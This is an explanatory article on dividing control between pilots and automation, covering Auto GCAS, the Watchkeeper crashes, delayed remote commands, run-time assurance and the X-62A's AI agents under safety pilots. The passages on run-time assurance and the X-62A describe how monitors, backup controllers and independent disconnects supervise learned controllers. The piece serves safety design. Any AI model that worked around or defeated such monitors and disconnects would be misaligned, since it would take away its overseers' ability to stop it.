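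Earlier efforts had used height above the ground, which is a poor measure because the same height can last several seconds or less than one. An aircraft flying at speed V in a dive of angle γ loses height at V sin γ. At 500 knots, or about 844 feet per second, a delay costs:

| Dive angle | Descent rate (feet per second) | Height lost in 0.3 s (feet) | Height lost in 1.5 s (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
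| 10° | 147 | 44 | 220 |
| 30° | 422 | 127 | 633 |
| 60° | 731 | 219 | 1,096 |

A fixed buffer of 600 feet would be about right in the 30-degree dive. In the 10-degree dive it would trigger a recovery with four seconds to spare, which pilots would find intrusive, and in the 60-degree dive it would leave only 0.8 seconds.

### Who has control during the recovery

Pilots could originally override an automatic recovery at any time. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an Aviation Week writer's account of flying with the system during its 1998 tests, explains that the test team allowed this because pilots insisted on final authority.

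The team changed its mind because of what happened in testing. Mark Skoog, the Air Force's test director for the research aircraft, said that even a slight override in the wrong direction took the aircraft below the minimum height set for the test. In some recoveries, the aircraft lost hundreds of feet because of an override lasting 0.3 seconds. This is plausible given the figures above. In a 60-degree dive at 500 knots, the aircraft loses 219 feet during a 0.3-second pause, and it loses more with a wrong input, which steepens the dive or tilts the wings' lift away from the vertical.

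The team then made the system block the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during a recovery but let the pilot pull harder, up to the angle-of-attack limit. The pilot could still end the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or by pushing the stick forward with 19 pounds (9 kg) of force.

This arrangement treats inputs according to their likely effect. Once the wings are level, a harder pull usually helps, while a roll can spoil the recovery. A pilot would naturally push firmly forward if the pull-up were a mistake, so he does not have to remember a button. At Nagoya, by contrast, pushing did not disengage the autopilot. However, a disoriented pilot who pushes hard enough can cancel a recovery he needs.

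Public accounts confirm only part of this rule for the fielded version:

| Pilot's input during a recovery | 1998 test version | Fielded F-16 version |
|---|---|---|
| Roll or yaw | Ignored | Probably still restricted |
| Harder pull | Accepted up to the angle-of-attack limit | Accepted, as in the 2016 recovery |
| Paddle switch | Ends the recovery | The pilot can end the recovery, but public accounts do not name the control |
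| Forward push of 19 pounds | Ends the recovery | Not confirmed |

Fabara states that the pilot can end the recovery at any time, and Lockheed Martin mentions an override function. Hobbs and colleagues list the ability to interrupt a recovery under "do no harm". The evidence on roll and yaw is indirect. Griffin and colleagues write that the recovery software must at times cancel the pilot's inputs, but they don't specify which ones. A 2017 hazard catalogue entry from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR repeats the full 1998 rule, but it cites the 1998 account, so it is not independent confirmation.

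On older F-16s with analog flight computers, cancelling an input requires some arithmetic. The existing autopilot on these aircraft has too little authority for the recovery, so Griffin and colleagues added the recovery command to the pilot's stick and pedal signals. If the pilot commands p and the recovery needs d, the software can add

c = d − p,

so that the total is p + c = d. Unlike with two Airbus sidesticks, one controller here measures the other's input and removes it.

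### What the flight tests covered

The first version of the system, in the mid-1980s, used a radar altimeter that measured height above the ground directly below, so it could not detect a mountain ahead. The developers switched to stored terrain maps in 1992. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) reports that by 2009 the research F-16 had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries over 22 years, with more than 40 evaluation pilots. That total covers work on avoiding both the ground and other aircraft. Skoog also credits the system with saving the research aircraft in 1995.

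The United States and Sweden ran the 1998 campaign together, completing more than 350 test manoeuvres in 29 flights. The crews reconstructed fatal accidents above an artificial floor. To simulate an unconscious pilot, they set the floor at 6,000 feet, rolled into a 5 g turn and let the nose drop. The aircraft was 55 degrees nose-down and descending at about 900 feet per second when the system took over, and its lowest point was 280 feet above the floor. The crews also lowered the floor to 50 feet and flew through desert hills about 200 feet up at more than 500 knots, and the system triggered no unwanted recoveries.

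The system worked, but the hardware it needed was too expensive for the fleet. Upgrades to the F-16 between 2000 and 2005 removed that obstacle, and a new round of tests followed in 2009 and 2010. Skoog's briefing set out how the crews would approach the danger in steps:

- Engineers would simulate every run first.
- The first flights would start their recoveries with at least four seconds of reaction time remaining.
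- Selected accident reconstructions would then go down to three seconds, two seconds and finally 1.5, stopping earlier if the crew reached its limit of comfort.
- A control room on the ground would call an abort if the speed, dive or bank left the planned range, and the pilot would squeeze the gun trigger to command an immediate recovery.

The campaign ended after 103 flights and 141 flight hours with more than 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010). That is about one every five minutes of flight. Fabara gives more than 2,000 for the same project, but the lower figure is probably more reliable because it comes from AFRL's announcement at the end of the campaign.

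If the crews kept to the plan, these reconstructions stopped where the system's normal working range begins. A recovery counts as nuisance-free only when less than 1.5 seconds remain, so engineers had to judge the tightest cases partly from simulation, which they checked against flights with more margin. This was a sensible way to protect the crews, but it left some problems for later. In 2016 Thuloweit reported that the test squadron was working on fixes for issues found in service.

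### What test pilots thought of it

Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so its value depends on whether they trust it. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*.

Avoiding false alarms mattered most because the pilots did not want automation interrupting a mission. They became much more accepting once they saw that it did not. Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who thought a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The test pilots also valued the system's demonstrated reliability and the arrowheads that let them anticipate a recovery. The manoeuvre was familiar, since pilots train to roll level and pull.

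Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots could trust the system too much. A pilot who expects it to take control might fly more aggressively, or use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground he can go. That would undermine the design, which assumes that pilots fly as they did before. The study did not measure whether pilots had changed how they fly.

The findings are useful, but they come from a small, expert group. Test pilots had seen many recoveries, and pilots in the 2016 student's squadron had been briefed on the system. Skoog, who managed the project, also co-wrote the study. None of this makes the findings wrong, but they show what persuaded these pilots, not how pilots across the fleet behave.

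### The service record by late 2026

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, which the head of its Israeli branch gave as a minimum in early December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). AFRL's count may be lower because its page is older. In 2012, Fabara reported a forecast that the system would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the F-16's remaining life. It has nearly reached the first number and has passed the second.

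These results are impressive, but they include only successes. Lockheed Martin does not list crashes the system failed to prevent, unwanted recoveries or hours flown with it switched off. Without those numbers, nobody outside the programme can calculate how often it works. AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, but Lyons and colleagues describe that as a design figure based on past accidents.

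The system's known limits follow from its design. It relies on GPS and stored terrain data, as AFRL notes, so it would not detect a tower missing from that data. It gives no protection when the landing gear is down or when the aircraft is too slow or close to a stall. It protects only against hitting the ground, but AFRL and Lockheed Martin have developed a combined system that also protects against collisions with other aircraft.

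Its use is spreading, though unevenly:

- **F-35:** The US military had expected to field the system around 2026, according to Mönch, but brought it forward to 2019. The F-35A's version prompts the pilot first and takes over if there is no response, as Host, in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*, reports. The plan is to cover more than 3,200 aircraft.
- **US Navy:** The Navy is about to start installing it on its F/A-18E/F Super Hornets and EA-18 Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.
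- **Israel:** The air force will add it to its F-16s under a contract worth tens of millions of dollars.
- **Taiwan:** An F-16V without the system crashed into the sea in January 2026. The air force has delayed completion of its retrofit from 2026 to the end of 2028, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). These aircraft have analog flight computers and need the hybrid type that Griffin and colleagues described in 2012.

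Aircraft without fly-by-wire controls are harder to equip with the system. Air & Space Forces Magazine explains that AFRL focused on fighters it could add software to, which excluded the F-15.

### Whether the record justifies lock-out elsewhere

The argument for copying Auto GCAS is that a pilot about to hit the ground may be the person least able to judge the situation, and that a brief override could ruin a recovery, as the tests showed. On this view, other systems should also ignore the pilot's inputs in an emergency.

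The saves are weaker evidence for lock-out than they appear. An unconscious pilot gives no deliberate commands, so the automatic recovery works whether or not the system ignores roll and yaw inputs. Lock-out matters when a pilot is awake but disoriented and steers the wrong way. The published totals do not separate the two groups. In the 2016 case, the pilot's own input increased the margin. The best evidence for lock-out is therefore Skoog's account of the 1998 tests, which is direct and physically plausible but covers only one aircraft and one manoeuvre.

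Auto GCAS also lets the pilot add pitch, end the recovery or switch the system off beforehand, so its record does not support a design that the pilot cannot override.

The conflict that Auto GCAS resolves is also unusually one-sided, because almost no pilot wants to hit the ground, and an alert pilot would already have pulled up by the time the system acts. At Nagoya, landing and going around were both reasonable goals, and the automation could not determine which was right. Auto GCAS also acts for only a few seconds and does not leave the aircraft out of trim. MCAS could keep acting for minutes, and locking out the Lion Air captain would have removed his main defence against it. The Voyager's envelope protection is more like Auto GCAS, since it acted briefly against a command that no pilot intended.

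NLR's catalogue entry recommends seriously considering the technology for wider use, including on airliners. The need is real, but the F-16's recovery would not transfer directly. Only the load above 1 g bends the flight path upwards, so at the same speed in a shallow dive, a 2 g pull-up needs about four times the height of a 5 g one. An airliner would have to start its gentler pull-up much earlier, when the crew might still have a good reason to continue. It might also need a choice of escape routes, because it could not climb over everything ahead. Trombetta (2016), in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, explored that approach for heavy aircraft.

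An airliner's cabin is a further obstacle. During a demonstration in 1998, the F-16 pushed to negative 1 g before rolling upright, and a data cartridge broke through the cover of its storage case and hit the canopy. Fighter pilots are strapped in and wear helmets, but a similar manoeuvre on an airliner could injure passengers and crew who were not wearing seat belts. An unneeded recovery would therefore violate the first of the F-16's three priorities.

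## Remote crews, AI pilots and optionally crewed military aircraft

A pilot in an F-16 can feel Auto GCAS take over because the aircraft rolls and pulls, but a crew in a ground station feels nothing. They watch a display fed by a radio link and send commands back over the same link. Many uncrewed aircraft also have no stick for the crew to move. The crew sends a request, such as an order to abort a landing, and software on board moves the control surfaces. If the request conflicts with what the software is already doing, the crew has no control column whose resistance would alert them.

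Engineers cannot predict how a machine-learned controller will behave by reading its code, as they can with a conventional autopilot, so they cannot list in advance every command it might give. The aircraft therefore needs a dependable way to take control away from the controller.

### Watchkeeper WK050: an engine cut during an automatic go-around

Watchkeeper is a surveillance drone that Thales supplied to the British Army. It weighs up to 500 kg and takes off and lands automatically. On 13 June 2018 one of them, WK050, crashed during testing at West Wales Airport, near Aberporth. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released its investigation report after a freedom of information request, with redactions to protect relations with allies and a contractor's technical details. BBC News' *MoD drone crashed into tree near Aberporth, report reveals* quotes the main findings, which give this sequence:

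1. The aircraft landed beyond its planned touchdown point and veered right.
2. Its computer did not register the landing.
3. As the aircraft neared the end of the runway, the computer aborted the landing and increased engine power.
4. The aircraft took off again and began to climb.
5. At 40 feet (12 metres), the pilot cut the engine.
6. The aircraft glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond the landing point.

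The investigators named the engine cut as the cause. They concluded that if the crew had done nothing, the aircraft would have completed its go-around and could have made another approach.

The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), on an earlier crash, explains the logic in more detail. It describes the 2015 system, and Thales may have changed the software by 2018. The onboard computer had full authority over the control surfaces, while the crew had what the inquiry called indirect control. The ground station had dedicated keys for urgent actions, including one to abort a landing and one to cut the engine.

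The computer moved through a series of landing states. After the wheels touched, it was supposed to register a "ground touch", confirm that the aircraft was staying down, and enter "free roll". From then on it would continue the landing roll until the aircraft's hook caught a cable across the runway. If it did not reach free roll within a set time, it aborted the landing. An abort before free roll put the aircraft into take-off mode and sent it to a go-around point. The software reported the reason to the operator afterwards.

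This timeout fits what happened to WK050. The computer was still treating the aircraft as airborne, so it responded with a go-around, which would have been correct if the aircraft had been in the air. A pilot watching the aircraft veer and then run towards the end of the runway would have had good reason to shut off the engine, but that command became destructive once the aircraft had left the ground.

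The authority rule gave the automation control of the flight path but let the crew cut the engine, whose thrust the automation needed to climb. Cutting the engine would have helped only if the aircraft had stayed on the runway. The abort key could not resolve the conflict, because it commanded the go-around that the computer had already begun.

The investigators were right that the engine cut turned a recoverable situation into a crash. But the landing logic's false abort created that situation and left the crew a few seconds to recognise that an aircraft they had just seen land was now flying a normal go-around. Calling the pilot's action "the cause" therefore gives too little weight to the landing logic.

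### One landing detector, two opposite errors

Watchkeeper had no switch on its main wheels to detect the ground, so its software inferred a landing from motion. Once a laser altimeter measured less than one metre, the software checked for a sufficiently large difference between vertical acceleration and pitch rate, because a landing normally produces an upward jolt and then drops the nose wheel.

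An earlier prototype had a mechanical switch. According to the inquiry, Thales removed it because similar switches had failed on the Hermes 450, the drone Watchkeeper was developed from, and because rough landing strips were likely to damage it. The nose gear kept a mechanical switch, but only to stop the laser and radar from operating on the ground. The flight computer did not use it to determine whether the aircraft had landed.

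The software had already made the reverse error in October 2014, when another Watchkeeper, WK031, registered a ground touch in turbulence while still in the air. It then lowered its nose, as it would after landing to press the nose wheel onto the runway, and dived into the ground. FlightGlobal's *Crashed Watchkeeper thought it had landed* reports that the system also indicated to the crew that the aircraft had landed. They learned of the crash from a radio call and then tried to cut the engine, but the data link was lost and the command had no effect.

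A third aircraft, WK006, crashed at Boscombe Down in November 2015. According to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016), the aircraft registered a touchdown and then a bounce. It would normally have gone around after several seconds without another ground contact.

In both earlier crashes the crews had selected Master Override, which told the computer to ignore every abort condition except a manual abort and continue landing. It was meant for situations where a go-around would put people at greater risk, but it also removed the protection that might have recovered the aircraft after a false touchdown. If the software detected a laser altimeter problem late in the approach while Master Override was on, it disregarded both altimeters and began checking for touchdown at 20 metres instead of 1 metre.

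According to the 2015 description, the same override would have suppressed the false abort on WK050. To decide whether to use it, a crew had to predict which way the landing detector might fail. They could instead override individual abort conditions, but the settings for ground proximity and altitude deviation were known to be swapped, so selecting one applied the other.

Remote crews have an advantage in that they can often ask for help before acting. The Defence Safety Authority (2016) noted that crews of the RAF's Reaper drones routinely consulted their commanders and industry experts. It found no evidence of a formal risk assessment before WK006's crew selected Master Override. Similar advice could have helped WK006's crew, but no crew could have consulted anyone during WK050's climb to 12 metres.

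Janes reported that, after two more crashes in early 2017, the UK's safety authority criticised the ministry for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works". The authority also thought the ministry had underused simulation and recorded data and had given crews a disproportionately complex system. Those crashes had different technical causes (icing in an airspeed probe and a suspected computer failure), but the criticism also applies to the overrides.

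An obvious remedy for WK050, disabling the engine-cut key in flight, would work better with an independent height measurement than with the landing detector. The computer still classed the aircraft as airborne when it was on the runway, so an interlock based on the detector would have disabled the key there too. Requiring several deliberate actions is not enough by itself to prevent an engine cut in flight. *Aeryon SkyRanger R60*, a report on a British police drone accident, describes an emergency cut-out that required the operator to hold a stylus over an icon, then tap it three times within three seconds. Someone did this in flight, and all four motors stopped.

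### Commands that arrive late

The published findings on WK050 do not attribute the crash to link delay. But delay makes this kind of error more likely, because a correct command can be wrong by the time it reaches the aircraft.

Suppose the picture takes half a second to reach the crew, the pilot takes two seconds to respond, and the command takes another half second to return. At Watchkeeper's approach speed of 55 knots, the aircraft travels 85 metres in those three seconds. If it has just left the runway and is climbing at 3 metres per second, it is 9 metres up when the command to cut the engine arrives. The times and climb rate are invented, but a command meant for an aircraft on the ground could plausibly reach it in the air, at almost the height where WK050 lost its engine.

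Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control for Unmanned Aircraft*, designed a rule for allocating control in this problem. They consider a drone that may be on a collision course with another aircraft and whose link to its remote pilot has a round-trip delay of 0.2 to 10 seconds. The drone can avoid the other aircraft automatically, but the remote pilot may prefer a different manoeuvre. A separate program, the allocation agent, determines how long to wait for the pilot.

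The agent uses a map of waiting times calculated in advance. For each combination of relative position, speed and heading, the calculation weighs two actions, waiting and evading. Evading scores zero. Each second of waiting scores

R = 1 − min(1220/d, 122/h),

where d is the predicted horizontal miss distance and h the vertical separation, both in metres. Waiting has a positive score as long as at least one separation is above its threshold. At 610 metres horizontally and 244 vertically, it scores 0.5. At 610 and 61 it scores −1, so the agent prefers to evade. The calculation also allows for the other aircraft changing course, with assumed probabilities for each change.

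In flight, the rule works like this:

- With no pilot command available, the agent waits only if the map allows at least four seconds and it predicts no loss of safe separation in a set period ahead. Otherwise the onboard system takes over.
- When a delayed command arrives, the agent checks whether it is safe in the aircraft's current situation. If so, the aircraft follows it.
- If the command is no longer safe, the agent looks for a safe manoeuvre in the same direction, such as a sharper left turn. Failing that, it looks for one on the same axis, and finally accepts any safe manoeuvre.

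Most waiting times were between five and ten seconds, which leaves little room for a slow link. A drone flying at 55 metres per second towards an aircraft approaching at 155 closes a 1,500-metre gap in about seven seconds, which is shorter than the longest delay in the study.

Tabassum and Bai tested the rule in 10,000 simulated encounters. With variable delay, an onboard system that took over whenever it lacked a pilot command did so 87,153 times. The rule reduced these handovers by 88%, to 10,278. The aircraft also received about 16% more pilot commands, and none of the encounters ended in a near mid-air collision. When the agent had to modify a command, it kept to the pilot's preferred approach in 84% of cases.

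The comparison does not show that the map is better than a simple timer. A fixed five-second wait also cut handovers by 88%, although the delay in that test was a constant five seconds, which is easier to handle. The simulated pilots were also unusually compatible with the automation, because they chose their manoeuvres using standard avoidance software that the simulator also had on board. Real pilots would sometimes want quite different manoeuvres, for reasons the software has no data about.

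The most transferable part of the design is checking each command when it arrives. On Watchkeeper, this check would have compared the command to cut the engine with the aircraft's height at that moment. It also gives an onboard program the final say, because the program can reject or rewrite a human command. That is easier to justify when the command is several seconds old than when it comes from a pilot in the cockpit, and the check is only as reliable as the onboard sensors. A check that relied on Watchkeeper's landing detector could have rejected a sensible engine cut on the runway.

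### Run-time assurance as an algorithm

Run-time assurance, which Auto GCAS applies to a human pilot, makes a similar check continuously and can also supervise a learned program. It has four parts:

1. **Monitor:** measures the aircraft's state and predicts what would happen if the backup controller took over now.
2. **Switching condition:** determines when waiting any longer would leave too little margin.
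3. **Backup controller:** flies a simple manoeuvre that engineers have tested thoroughly.
4. **Return rule:** determines when, and to whom, the backup gives control back.

The switching test is the one Auto GCAS uses to avoid the ground, applied to any safety limit. The main controller keeps control as long as the predicted recovery stays outside a buffer around the limit. The monitor only has to check that the backup could still rescue the aircraft, regardless of why the main controller gave a command.

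An invented example shows how much depends on the prediction. An aircraft must stay above a minimum height. It is descending at w = 100 metres per second, and the backup needs τ = 0.5 seconds to respond before it accelerates the aircraft upwards at a = 20 metres per second squared. The recovery uses

D = wτ + w²/2a = 50 + 250 = 300 metres.

With a 50-metre buffer, the backup takes over 350 metres above the minimum. These are the results if one assumption is wrong:

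| Condition | Height the recovery needs (m) | Lowest point relative to the minimum (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as predicted | 300 | 50 above |
| Response takes 1 second | 350 | 0 |
| Aircraft accelerates upwards at only 15 m/s² | 383 | 33 below |
| Altitude reading is 100 m too high | 300 | 50 below |

In each failure, the monitor and backup follow their rules exactly. A larger buffer would allow for these errors but would interrupt the main controller earlier. The same trade-off gave Auto GCAS its narrow timing window.

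The return rule can also fail if the backup returns control as soon as the margin is positive and the main controller immediately commands another dive, because the two will then alternate rapidly. Designers can prevent this by requiring a larger margin for the return than for the takeover, or by keeping the main controller off until a person re-engages it. The second option requires a person who is ready to fly, which a remote pilot with a five-second delay may not be.

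Limits can also conflict with each other. A terrain monitor may command a climb while a traffic monitor commands a descent, and a backup designed for one hazard may worsen the other. Designers then also need a rule for which monitor has authority. A learned controller trained with a monitor in place may come to depend on its corrections, so it needs to be tested separately without the monitor.

Some versions do not switch completely. Hobbs and colleagues also describe filters that change the main controller's command as little as possible. If u₀ is that command and h measures the margin to a limit, the filter chooses the command u that minimises

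(u − u₀)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Far from the limit, h is large and the aircraft may approach quickly. As h shrinks, the permitted rate of approach shrinks with it, reaching zero at the limit. This avoids an abrupt takeover, but it can also conceal one. A pilot whose command produces a weaker response than expected may not know that a filter is responsible. The Cyclone's crew faced that kind of uncertainty, although their software was working against recovery and a correctly designed filter would assist it.

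### The X-62A: a safety pilot over a learned controller

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to imitate other aircraft. Engineers can load experimental control software into it, and an upgrade allowed that software to include AI agents. According to DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency, four teams from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory flew different agents on it for the agency's Air Combat Evolution programme. The agency had planned to begin with smaller aircraft but went straight to the full-size jet, which saved a year or more.

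AFRL counts 12 flight tests with AI agents between 1 and 16 December 2022. The agents came from its own programme and DARPA's, and flew against simulated opponents. DARPA later counted 21 test flights for its programme between December 2022 and September 2023, and said its teams had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time. By September 2023 an agent was flying dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it at closing speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour.

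The authority rule gave priority to the humans on board. According to Edwards Air Force Base, safety pilots could disengage the AI independently with a safety switch. A disconnect that relied on the AI's cooperation would be useless if the AI were at fault. The base also says that machine learning was historically prohibited in this role partly because of a lack of independent control.

The aircraft could also disengage the agent automatically. As an in-flight simulator, it has long had "safety trips", which disengage the experimental software and restore the ordinary F-16 controls when a monitored value goes out of limits. The agent could not overrule a safety trip or the pilot's decision to take control. Public accounts of the dogfights do not include the safety-trip limits.

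*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes a more gradual form of protection on the same aircraft. Its filter enforced limits on g, altitude and horizontal position, separately and in combination, and changed commands only as much as necessary. The tests, in which the filter supervised a human pilot, are good evidence that such a filter can work on a fighter, but less direct evidence of how it would handle a learned agent that repeatedly pushes against the limits.

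The safety pilots did not have to use the switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how rare takeovers would be in service. The published statement covers only the dogfights, not every flight. Even if no pilot had intervened in any of the 21 flights, a true rate of about 13% per flight would be compatible with the data at the usual 95% confidence level, since 0.87²¹ is roughly 0.05. The software also changed between flights, so the 21 flights were not repeated tests of one controller.

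DARPA reported no major problems in the first flights but found differences from the simulations. Those differences are a reason to keep an independent way to disengage the agent, even when it has performed well in a simulator.

Testing has since moved to other tasks, including missile evasion. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports flights with an agent trained to evade missiles, again with test pilots on board who could disengage it. The aircraft is also due to receive a radar, which would let agents react to targets they detect themselves. The safety pilot's job is harder in missile evasion than in a planned dogfight, because a violent manoeuvre may be the correct response. The pilot has a second or two to distinguish it from a malfunction, while under the g-forces it produces.

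### The optionally piloted Black Hawk

Sikorsky's optionally piloted Black Hawk can fly with two pilots, one or none. With support from DARPA, the company converted an older UH-60A to fly-by-wire and installed its MATRIX autonomy system. A cockpit switch selects the number of pilots. This settles one authority question before take-off, since everyone involved should know whether a person on board is expected to fly.

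The people directing the aircraft mostly supervise. A pilot on board can fly by hand or give the autonomy system a task through a tablet. In 2018 an Army pilot used a tablet and hand controllers to direct a smaller Sikorsky helicopter with the same technology. A remote operator also sends goals, such as a destination or a landing site, and the system works out the route and moves the controls. Delay matters less for a goal than for a stick movement, because a landing site chosen two seconds ago is usually still suitable.

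The main tests have progressively moved the operator further from the cockpit:

| Date | Test | Who directed the flight |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | First flight with nobody on board, about 30 minutes, at Fort Campbell, Kentucky | The autonomy system, following a planned mission |
| October 2022 | Uncrewed cargo and casualty evacuation missions in Arizona | The autonomy system, with a ground operator able to redirect it by radio and tablet |
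| October 2024 | Flight in Connecticut | An operator in Washington, about 300 miles away, sending goals by tablet |
| August 2025 | Resupply missions during a military exercise in Michigan | A National Guard soldier with a tablet, including from a boat on Lake Huron |

One of the October 2022 missions tested a transfer of authority. The helicopter was carrying a sling load when the scenario introduced a threat near its planned landing site. The ground operator took over the mission and ordered the helicopter to release the load and land elsewhere to collect a casualty. The operator changed the goal while the onboard system kept flying, so the two never sent opposing commands to the rotor.

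This is a sensible way to avoid a force-fight conflict, but, as WK050 illustrates, a remote operator can change only the goals the system offers. If the autonomy system's estimate of its own state is wrong, a new destination will not correct it, and the operator may resort to a cruder command such as an engine cut.

The demonstrations also leave the hardest case largely untested in public, where onboard pilots, a remote operator and an autonomy system could give conflicting commands. Sikorsky's announcements describe each in charge at different times, but do not specify how far a pilot must move the controls to take over from the autonomy system, whether a remote operator can override an onboard pilot, or what the helicopter does if two commands conflict. A successful mission is weak evidence on those points because everyone taking part was trying to achieve the same result.

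In 2024 DARPA gave Sikorsky a contract to install the system on the Army's experimental fly-by-wire Black Hawk, the UH-60MX, which would let the Army examine these questions itself. In October 2025 the company presented a version of the Black Hawk with no cockpit. This design eliminates conflicts with an onboard pilot, but it also means no one can take over without a radio link.

Some uncrewed fighters intended to accompany crewed ones also fly without a remote pilot directly working the controls. Anduril said nobody used a remote stick and throttle to fly its YFQ-44A on the aircraft's first flight in October 2025. The aircraft managed its own controls and power while carrying out a planned mission under human supervision. A supervisor who disagrees with what such an aircraft is doing can intervene only by giving orders its software accepts.

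## What the cases show about designing authority rules

In most of these conflicts, the equipment that determined whose command reached the control surfaces worked as designed. The table compares the authority rules.

| Case | Who opposed whom | Authority rule | What the human could perceive | How the conflict could end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A300, Nagoya, 1994 | First officer pushing, autopilot going around | Pilot could overpower the elevator; autopilot kept the stabilizer | Heavy column, mode display, silent trim | Disconnect button or trim wheel | 264 deaths |
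| Saab 2000, Sumburgh, 2014 | Pilots pulling, autopilot descending to 2,000 feet | Column and trim commands added together | Heavy column, amber letters, one chime | Disconnect button | Dive to 1,100 feet, no injuries |
| Voyager ZZ333, 2014 | Co-pilot pulling, camera pushing the captain's stick | Stick commands added together, within envelope limits | "Dual input" voice | Priority button or removing the camera | Lost 4,440 feet, recovered automatically |
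| ATR 72, Sydney, 2014 | Captain pulling, first officer pushing | Linked columns that separate under opposing force | Heavy controls, no alert | One pilot letting go | Damaged tail, one broken leg |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Pilots pulling, MCAS trimming nose-down | Trim switches interrupted MCAS; pulling did not | Heavy column, stall warning, moving trim wheel | Cutout switches | 346 deaths |
| Cyclone, 2020 | Pilot pulling, flight director holding airspeed | Pilot could override while a bias accumulated | Mode display, weak response | Deselecting the mode | Six deaths |
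| F-35A, Eglin, 2020 | Pilot pulling, control law holding the nose down | Control law set the tail position | Weak response | No control for it | Aircraft lost, pilot ejected |
| Boeing 777, Paris, 2022 | Co-pilot pulling, captain pushing | Linked columns; average of the two once separated | Force on the column, no alert | One pilot letting go | Landed safely |
| F-16, Arizona, 2016 | Unconscious pilot, automatic recovery | Recovery takes control; pilot can add pull or cancel | Converging arrowheads, then the roll and pull | By itself, once clear of the ground | Pilot and aircraft saved |
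| Watchkeeper WK050, 2018 | Remote pilot cutting the engine, computer going around | Computer moved the surfaces; crew could stop the engine | No control forces | Letting the go-around continue | Aircraft crashed |

In seven of the ten rows, a pilot could feel too much force or too little response, but neither identifies the opponent.

Most of the crews also had a control that would have ended the conflict, but they had to know what was wrong before they would think to use it. The Voyager's envelope protection and the F-16's recovery did not depend on the pilots knowing what was wrong. The Saab's autopilot also disconnected without the pilots knowing, but only because of a lucky data fault. An authority rule should therefore let a conflict end through something the pilot is already doing, or end it automatically.

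### Why neither side can always win

Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, review a common formula from research on cars:

u = λh + (1 − λ)c,

where h is the human's command, c is the computer's and λ is the human's share, between 0 and 1. "The human always wins" means λ = 1, and "the automation always wins" means λ = 0.

Setting λ = 1 fails on the Voyager, where a camera was pushing the captain's stick. It also fails on the F-16, whose pilot was unconscious, and on WK050, where the human command was the destructive one. It does not resolve the conflict on the ATR, because both commands came from humans.

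Setting λ = 0 would have been worse on the 737 MAX, because the captain of Lion Air 610 could not have trimmed against MCAS. It would also have failed at Nagoya, where the autopilot was working properly but flying a go-around that the crew did not want.

A value in between does not solve the problem either, because averaging two opposed commands achieves neither aim.

Some researchers vary the share of control instead. In *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control* (Owan, Garbini and Devasia, 2015), a robot arm and a human operator put a peg into a hole together. The robot's share was 1 − P, where P was the estimated probability that the robot would fail. The operator therefore gained control near the hole, where an error in the robot's stored position mattered most. The shared system tolerated position errors more than five times as large as those the robot could handle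 alone.

Two details of this laboratory task are warnings for aircraft. When the two commands differed widely near the hole, control switched rapidly between human and machine until the researchers smoothed the changes with a 0.08-second filter. They also proposed the formula 1 − P₁P₂ for several independent kinds of failure, but it gives the machine too much control. If one failure has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the formula gives the machine a 91% share, although the chance that neither failure occurs is only 9%.

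The method also needs an accurate value of P. The original MCAS did not estimate whether its sensor was wrong, so such a rule would have given it nearly full authority.

### Should force disconnect the automation?

A pilot who opposes an autopilot is already pushing or pulling on the controls, so a disconnect triggered by force works without the pilot having to diagnose the problem. SKYbrary's *SE032*, a summary of a safety measure against loss of control, recommends that automation on new airliners yield to significant manual force.

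Under the same measure, designers should also prevent an autopilot's monitors from disconnecting it while it is properly correcting a deviation. Unwanted disconnects have drawbacks, and the Cyclone investigators worried about pilots who were relying on the automation in another axis.

These objections apply mainly to a disconnect that switches everything off at a single threshold. A two-stage rule would address most of them. A light opposing force would stop automatic trim, the part of the conflict that does lasting harm, and a heavier or longer one would disconnect the automation on that axis only. On the Boeing 747, 757 and 767, the autopilot can already stay engaged without trimming against the pilot.

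The timing of a handover matters too. Eraslan and colleagues tested it with 15 volunteers, only one of them a pilot, who used a joystick to follow a moving target on a desktop simulator. An autopilot flew first. After 50 seconds the simulated aircraft abruptly became slower to respond, and a sound signaled the volunteer to take over. The researchers compared three alert times. One alert sounded when the rate of change in the autopilot's remaining control travel moved more than three standard deviations from normal.

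| Alert | Delay after the fault (s) | Tracking error | Increase in error after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 5.5 | 383 | 216 |
| Immediate | 0 | 354 | 82 |
| Based on remaining control travel | 1.1 | 348 | 26 |
| None (autopilot alone) | – | 478 | – |

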